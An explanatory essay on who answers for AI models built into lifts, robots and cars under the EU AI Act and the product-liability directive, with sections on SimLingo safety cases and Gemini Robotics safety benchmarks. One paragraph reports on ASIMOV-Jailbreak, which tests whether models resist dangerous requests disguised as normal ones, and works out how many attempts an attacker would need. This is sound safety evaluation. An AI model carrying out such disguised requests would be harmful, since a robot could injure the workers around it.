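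Developers of bought-in or general-purpose models rarely disclose their training data in detail. A summary might mention public web pages and licensed videos, but a robot maker needs to know how many images show people kneeling or half hidden by a pallet.

A robot maker could connect a chat model whose developer tested only the accuracy and tone of its answers and may never have expected it to move a robot arm. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may also replace or withdraw a version, and the robot maker's test results may not apply to the next one.

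The integrator can still test the model without seeing inside it, but has to guess which scenes are difficult for the model. The developer may already have a list of known failures, so the law needs to specify whether the developer must share it.

### What Article 25 requires

Article 25 of the AI Act divides responsibility along the supply chain. For lifts, toys and other products still in Section A, it applies to embedded AI from 2 August 2028. A manufacturer that sells such a product under its own name counts as the provider of any high-risk AI safety component in it. A lift maker that buys a model to detect obstacles in the doorway therefore takes on all the provider's duties, including those covering training data it has never seen.

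A company also becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, this last rule expressly covers general-purpose AI systems. It would apply to a lift maker that took a general system for describing images and used it to watch the doors.

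The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the new one. The 2026 amendment lists what this includes:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

This is close to what an engineer needs for a safety element out of context, although Article 25 also protects the original provider's trade secrets.

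The original provider can opt out by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. The lift maker would then have all the duties and no right to the documents. The warning makes this less unfair, because the lift maker can choose another system. The danger is that it uses the system anyway and fills the gaps in its technical file with guesses.

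A separate paragraph covers companies that supply parts of a high-risk system, and the amendment explicitly added AI models to it. The supplier and the provider must specify in a written agreement the information, access and help that the provider needs to comply. This paragraph has no opt-out, but it exempts those who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The developer of a free general-purpose model probably could not sign an agreement with everyone who downloads it.

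The European Parliament and Council also added fines for breaching these duties, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for smaller companies). The fines apply to "providers and operators". As the Act defines them, these terms include developers of general-purpose models but may not include a company that supplies only a specialised model as a part. Such a company would have to sign an agreement but might not be fined for refusing.

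| Situation | Who has the provider's duties | What the model's developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Lift maker builds in a bought, specialised model | Lift maker | A written agreement on information and access |
| Lift maker gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose | Lift maker | Documents, known failures and test access, unless it has opted out |
| Lift maker uses a free, open-source specialised model | Lift maker | Nothing under Article 25 |
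| Lift maker uses a free, open-source general-purpose model | Lift maker | A written agreement |
| Robot maker or carmaker builds in any of these models | Article 25 does not apply | Whatever the contract says |

### The gap for robots and cars

The last row follows from Article 2(2), under which Article 25 does not apply to high-risk AI in any Section B product. Article 25 is also missing from the list of provisions that the Commission must reflect in machinery law.

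That list does include Article 11, on technical documentation. The AI Act requires this documentation to describe how the provider used other companies' pre-trained systems and, where relevant, where the training data came from. If the Commission carries this requirement over, a robot maker will have to document a bought-in model even though its supplier has no matching duty to help.

The Machinery Regulation places duties on a supplier that sells a safety component, but it defines that term too narrowly to include a model that controls a robot arm's ordinary movements. For cars, the UN rules require the maker's safety management system to cover suppliers, so the carmaker is again responsible for obtaining the information from them.

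The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models probably still apply, because Article 2(2) limits only the rules for high-risk systems. Developers of these models must give companies that build on them documentation of the model's capabilities and limits. But the documentation describes the model in general, not its behaviour in a robot cell, and developers of most open-source models are exempt from providing it. A model that outputs only movements may not count as general-purpose, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines apply that term mainly to models that generate language, images or video.

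Contracts have to cover the remaining gaps. A large carmaker can refuse to buy a model without access for testing, notice of updates and a list of known failures. A small robot maker that accepts a large AI company's standard terms has much less influence, and an injured worker normally cannot enforce a contract between two companies. The Commission could help indirectly by requiring robot makers to hold specified information about any bought-in model before they sell the robot. Suppliers would then have to provide that information to win the robot makers' business.

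### Product liability for the model

Product-liability law can hold the supplier directly liable, but only after someone has suffered harm. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, which the 1985 directive it replaces did not. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent.

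Suppose a robot's bought-in model fails to detect a kneeling worker and the arm breaks her shoulder. She can claim from the robot maker if the robot was defective. She can also claim from the model's supplier if the model was defective, made the robot defective, and was built into the robot with its maker's consent. Either company may have to pay the full amount and then try to recover a share from the other. The supplier cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to her. But if the supplier is a small software company, the robot maker can agree in advance not to recover money from it.

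The supplier can defend itself by showing that the defect came from the robot's design or from the robot maker's instructions. Written assumptions would help a court decide. If a supplier had stated that its specialised detector worked only for people standing, and the robot maker relied on it to detect people kneeling, the robot's design would seem to be at fault. If the model were general-purpose and had no stated assumptions, the court would have to work out how much safety the public could expect from a model that nobody had sold as a robot controller.

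The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If the worker has a plausible case, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the worker may need to show only that a defect was likely. A robot maker that cannot explain its own model is in a weak position in court, which gives it a reason to demand documents from the supplier before the sale. But a company has to disclose only evidence at its disposal, so a worker who sues only the robot maker may learn nothing about the training data.

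Liability law does little about near misses like the one in the unions' forklift story, because there is no damage to claim for. A factory also cannot claim for smashed stock under the directive, which protects only individuals and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes.

### Models that turn images and words into movement

Vision-language-action models make it harder to specify what a bought-in model must do. These models take in camera images and an instruction in words, and output movements, typically as the next positions of a robot's joints or the next few seconds of a car's path. In most of them, a large network derived from a language model processes the images and words together. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text and train it further on recordings of robots or cars.

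Hawkins's stop-sign car uses a separate model to draw a box around each sign, so testers can count how often the box is missing. A vision-language-action model can brake for a stop sign without producing a box or a label. In that case, testers have no detections to count and can't check whether the model meets a requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames.

The model produces words and movements as separate outputs. If testers ask it whether a stop sign is in view, a correct answer does not prove that the same information controls the brakes.

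A more useful requirement would apply to the planned path. Testers could show the model recordings of a vehicle approaching stop signs at 30 miles per hour on wet roads. At 50.72 metres from the line, the planned path should already include a stop. Testers could then erase the sign from the same images and check that the planned path no longer includes a stop, which would confirm that the model was reacting to the sign rather than, for example, the shape of the junction.

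This would test the component without a separate detector, but it has two weaknesses. Recorded images do not change when the model steers differently, so the test would miss errors that build up over several seconds. The requirement also depends on one car's speed and brakes, so a supplier with ten customers might need ten versions of it.

### A safety case for SimLingo

Letting people instruct a car in words creates hazards that a stop-sign detector does not have. For example, a passenger might tell the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for such cases and applies it to SimLingo, a published research model that drives a simulated car using only a camera.

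They began with a conventional hazard analysis. They listed five functions that SimLingo should perform, such as interpreting the camera images and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, including intersections, lane changes and reversing. For each situation, they worked out what could happen if a function failed, and rated how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. They then added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction.

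The analysis led to two reusable templates for part of a safety case. One is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is for arguing that it accepts suitable ones. Each template divides its main claim by driving situation into claims narrow enough to support with evidence.

The second template is necessary because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. Yu and colleagues justify it partly on the grounds that the simulated car would otherwise collect penalty points. A better reason is that, on a real road, ignoring a passenger who shouts that a child has run out could be fatal.

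They also found that developers need to label each instruction as safe or dangerous for its context. "Reverse" is safe in an empty car park and dangerous with a pedestrian behind the car. The claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions therefore depends on what the car can see, and a single forward-facing camera would not show the pedestrian. A requirement on perception is still needed, even without a separate detector.

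The study provides a structure for the argument but does not measure how often SimLingo refuses dangerous instructions. Its evidence comes from SimLingo's documentation and outputs, and its claims apply only in the simulator. None of the nine situations concerns weather or light. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous instructions, deliberately misleading instructions and conflicting sensor data to future work. They were able to study SimLingo because its developers had published it, but a robot maker that rents a model from a large AI company may not have the documents to fill in the same templates.

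### Google DeepMind's safeguards for robots

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics is a prominent set of models that robot makers can buy in. The embodied reasoning (ER) model plans the task and follows its progress, and a vision-language-action model moves the arms and hands. Version 2.5 of the second model came out on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced it that day as the company's most capable vision-language-action model.

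Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes layers of semantic, physical and operational safeguards, used together because no single layer is a perfect barrier. The semantic layer concerns whether the model recognises that a request is dangerous. For physical safety, Google's *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ*, the Japanese announcement of the first version, cites established measures such as avoiding collisions and limiting contact forces. Developers can connect the Gemini Robotics-ER model to each robot's safety controllers. Much of the responsibility for physical safety therefore stays with the robot maker, who can put conventional safeguards around the model. The Mercedes CLA similarly pairs its AI with classical driving software.

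Google DeepMind has also published several benchmarks. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, test whether models understand, for example, that a box may be too heavy to lift or that a child should not be handed hot coffee. ASIMOV-Agentic tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe commands, notices impossible tasks and asks a person for help, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

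The newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, contains hundreds of dangerous requests disguised as normal ones. Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for ER 2, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Neither figure is for Gemini Robotics 2.5. If each new attempt had an independent 18% chance of success against ER 2 and 0.5% against Argon, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting past ER 2 within four attempts and past Argon within 139.

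These tests are useful for comparing models, but a robot cell needs other figures:

| Test | What it measures | What the robot maker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| ASIMOV-2.0 | Understanding of physical dangers | How often the robot acts on that understanding |
| ASIMOV-Agentic | Refusing unsafe commands and asking for help | Dangerous failures per hour of real work |
| Human proximity | Noticing people near the robot | Longest delay, and miss rate for each posture |
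| ASIMOV-Jailbreak | Resisting disguised dangerous requests | Success rate of an attacker who keeps trying |

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stops a humanoid robot when someone is nearby and lets it continue only when the area is clear. They do not give the stopping delay. In a separate test of how precisely ER 2 can find a moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, its average error was 0.96 seconds. If the model were that late in detecting a person, that person could walk about 1.5 metres before being detected. The separation formula also requires the longest delay, which an average does not give.

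### Why 96% is not a safety figure

Google DeepMind tested version 2.5 with the robot maker Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid took metal brackets from loose bins and placed them in containers in the order needed on the line. According to 凤凰网科技, it succeeded 96% of the time, with the ER model tracking the work and version 2.5 controlling the arms and hands.

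The figure measures how often the robot places a bracket correctly, so a model could reach 100% and still be dangerous. If the robot dropped a bracket without endangering anyone, that would count as a failure. If it swung its arm through the space where a worker had been standing a moment earlier and then placed the bracket correctly, that would count as a success.

The companies did not say how many attempts the robot made. If it succeeded in 24 out of 25, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to almost 100%. If it succeeded in 960 out of 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%.

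Engineers also measure safety functions by dangerous failures per hour, and the permitted rates are far lower. If the robot handles one bracket a minute, a 4% failure rate means 2.4 failures an hour. Performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If the model alone had to meet that limit, fewer than one in 2.4 million of its failures could be dangerous, and a task success rate can't show whether that is the case.

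A model's success at one task is also a poor guide to its success at another. Version 2.5 closed a toolbox in 93% of attempts but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The previous version unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36%, according to company charts reported in Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

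Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that performance in the trial improved markedly after a few weeks of additional training and dropped only slightly on the real Mercedes line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). The additional training matters for responsibility because the original developer's safety tests may no longer apply to the retrained model that is moving the arm.

### Evidence that would settle the question

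For a robot, a testable requirement would be that it starts to stop within a set time whenever someone enters its path. If people did so ten times an hour and there were no other safeguard, the model could react too late at most once in ten million approaches to meet the limit for performance level d. As with the stop-sign car, checking that limit would take 30 million approaches without a late reaction, which is unrealistic with real people or dummies. Testers could use simulation only if they first showed that it predicted the rate of late reactions on real robots.

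An outside safeguard would make the requirement much easier to test. If force limiting or a light barrier prevented injury in all but one of every 10,000 late reactions, the model could react too late once in 1,000 approaches and still meet the requirement. Testers could check that rate with 3,000 approaches in which the model never reacts too late. The calculation holds only if the safeguard does not tend to fail in the same situations as the model.

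It also matters whether a supplier's evidence carries over from one robot to another. A laboratory could measure how often the same model reacts late on several robots with different speeds and reaches, predict the rate for an untested robot, and then test that robot to check the prediction. It should repeat the experiment with reworded instructions and after the robot maker has trained the model further.

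If the predictions held, suppliers could state assumptions and failure rates for these models, as they do for other parts, and integrators could check them. But if a rephrased instruction or a few weeks of training changed the failure rate unpredictably, a supplier's figures would be of little use to the next robot maker. That company would have to repeat the tests for every version or rely on safeguards that work whatever the model does.
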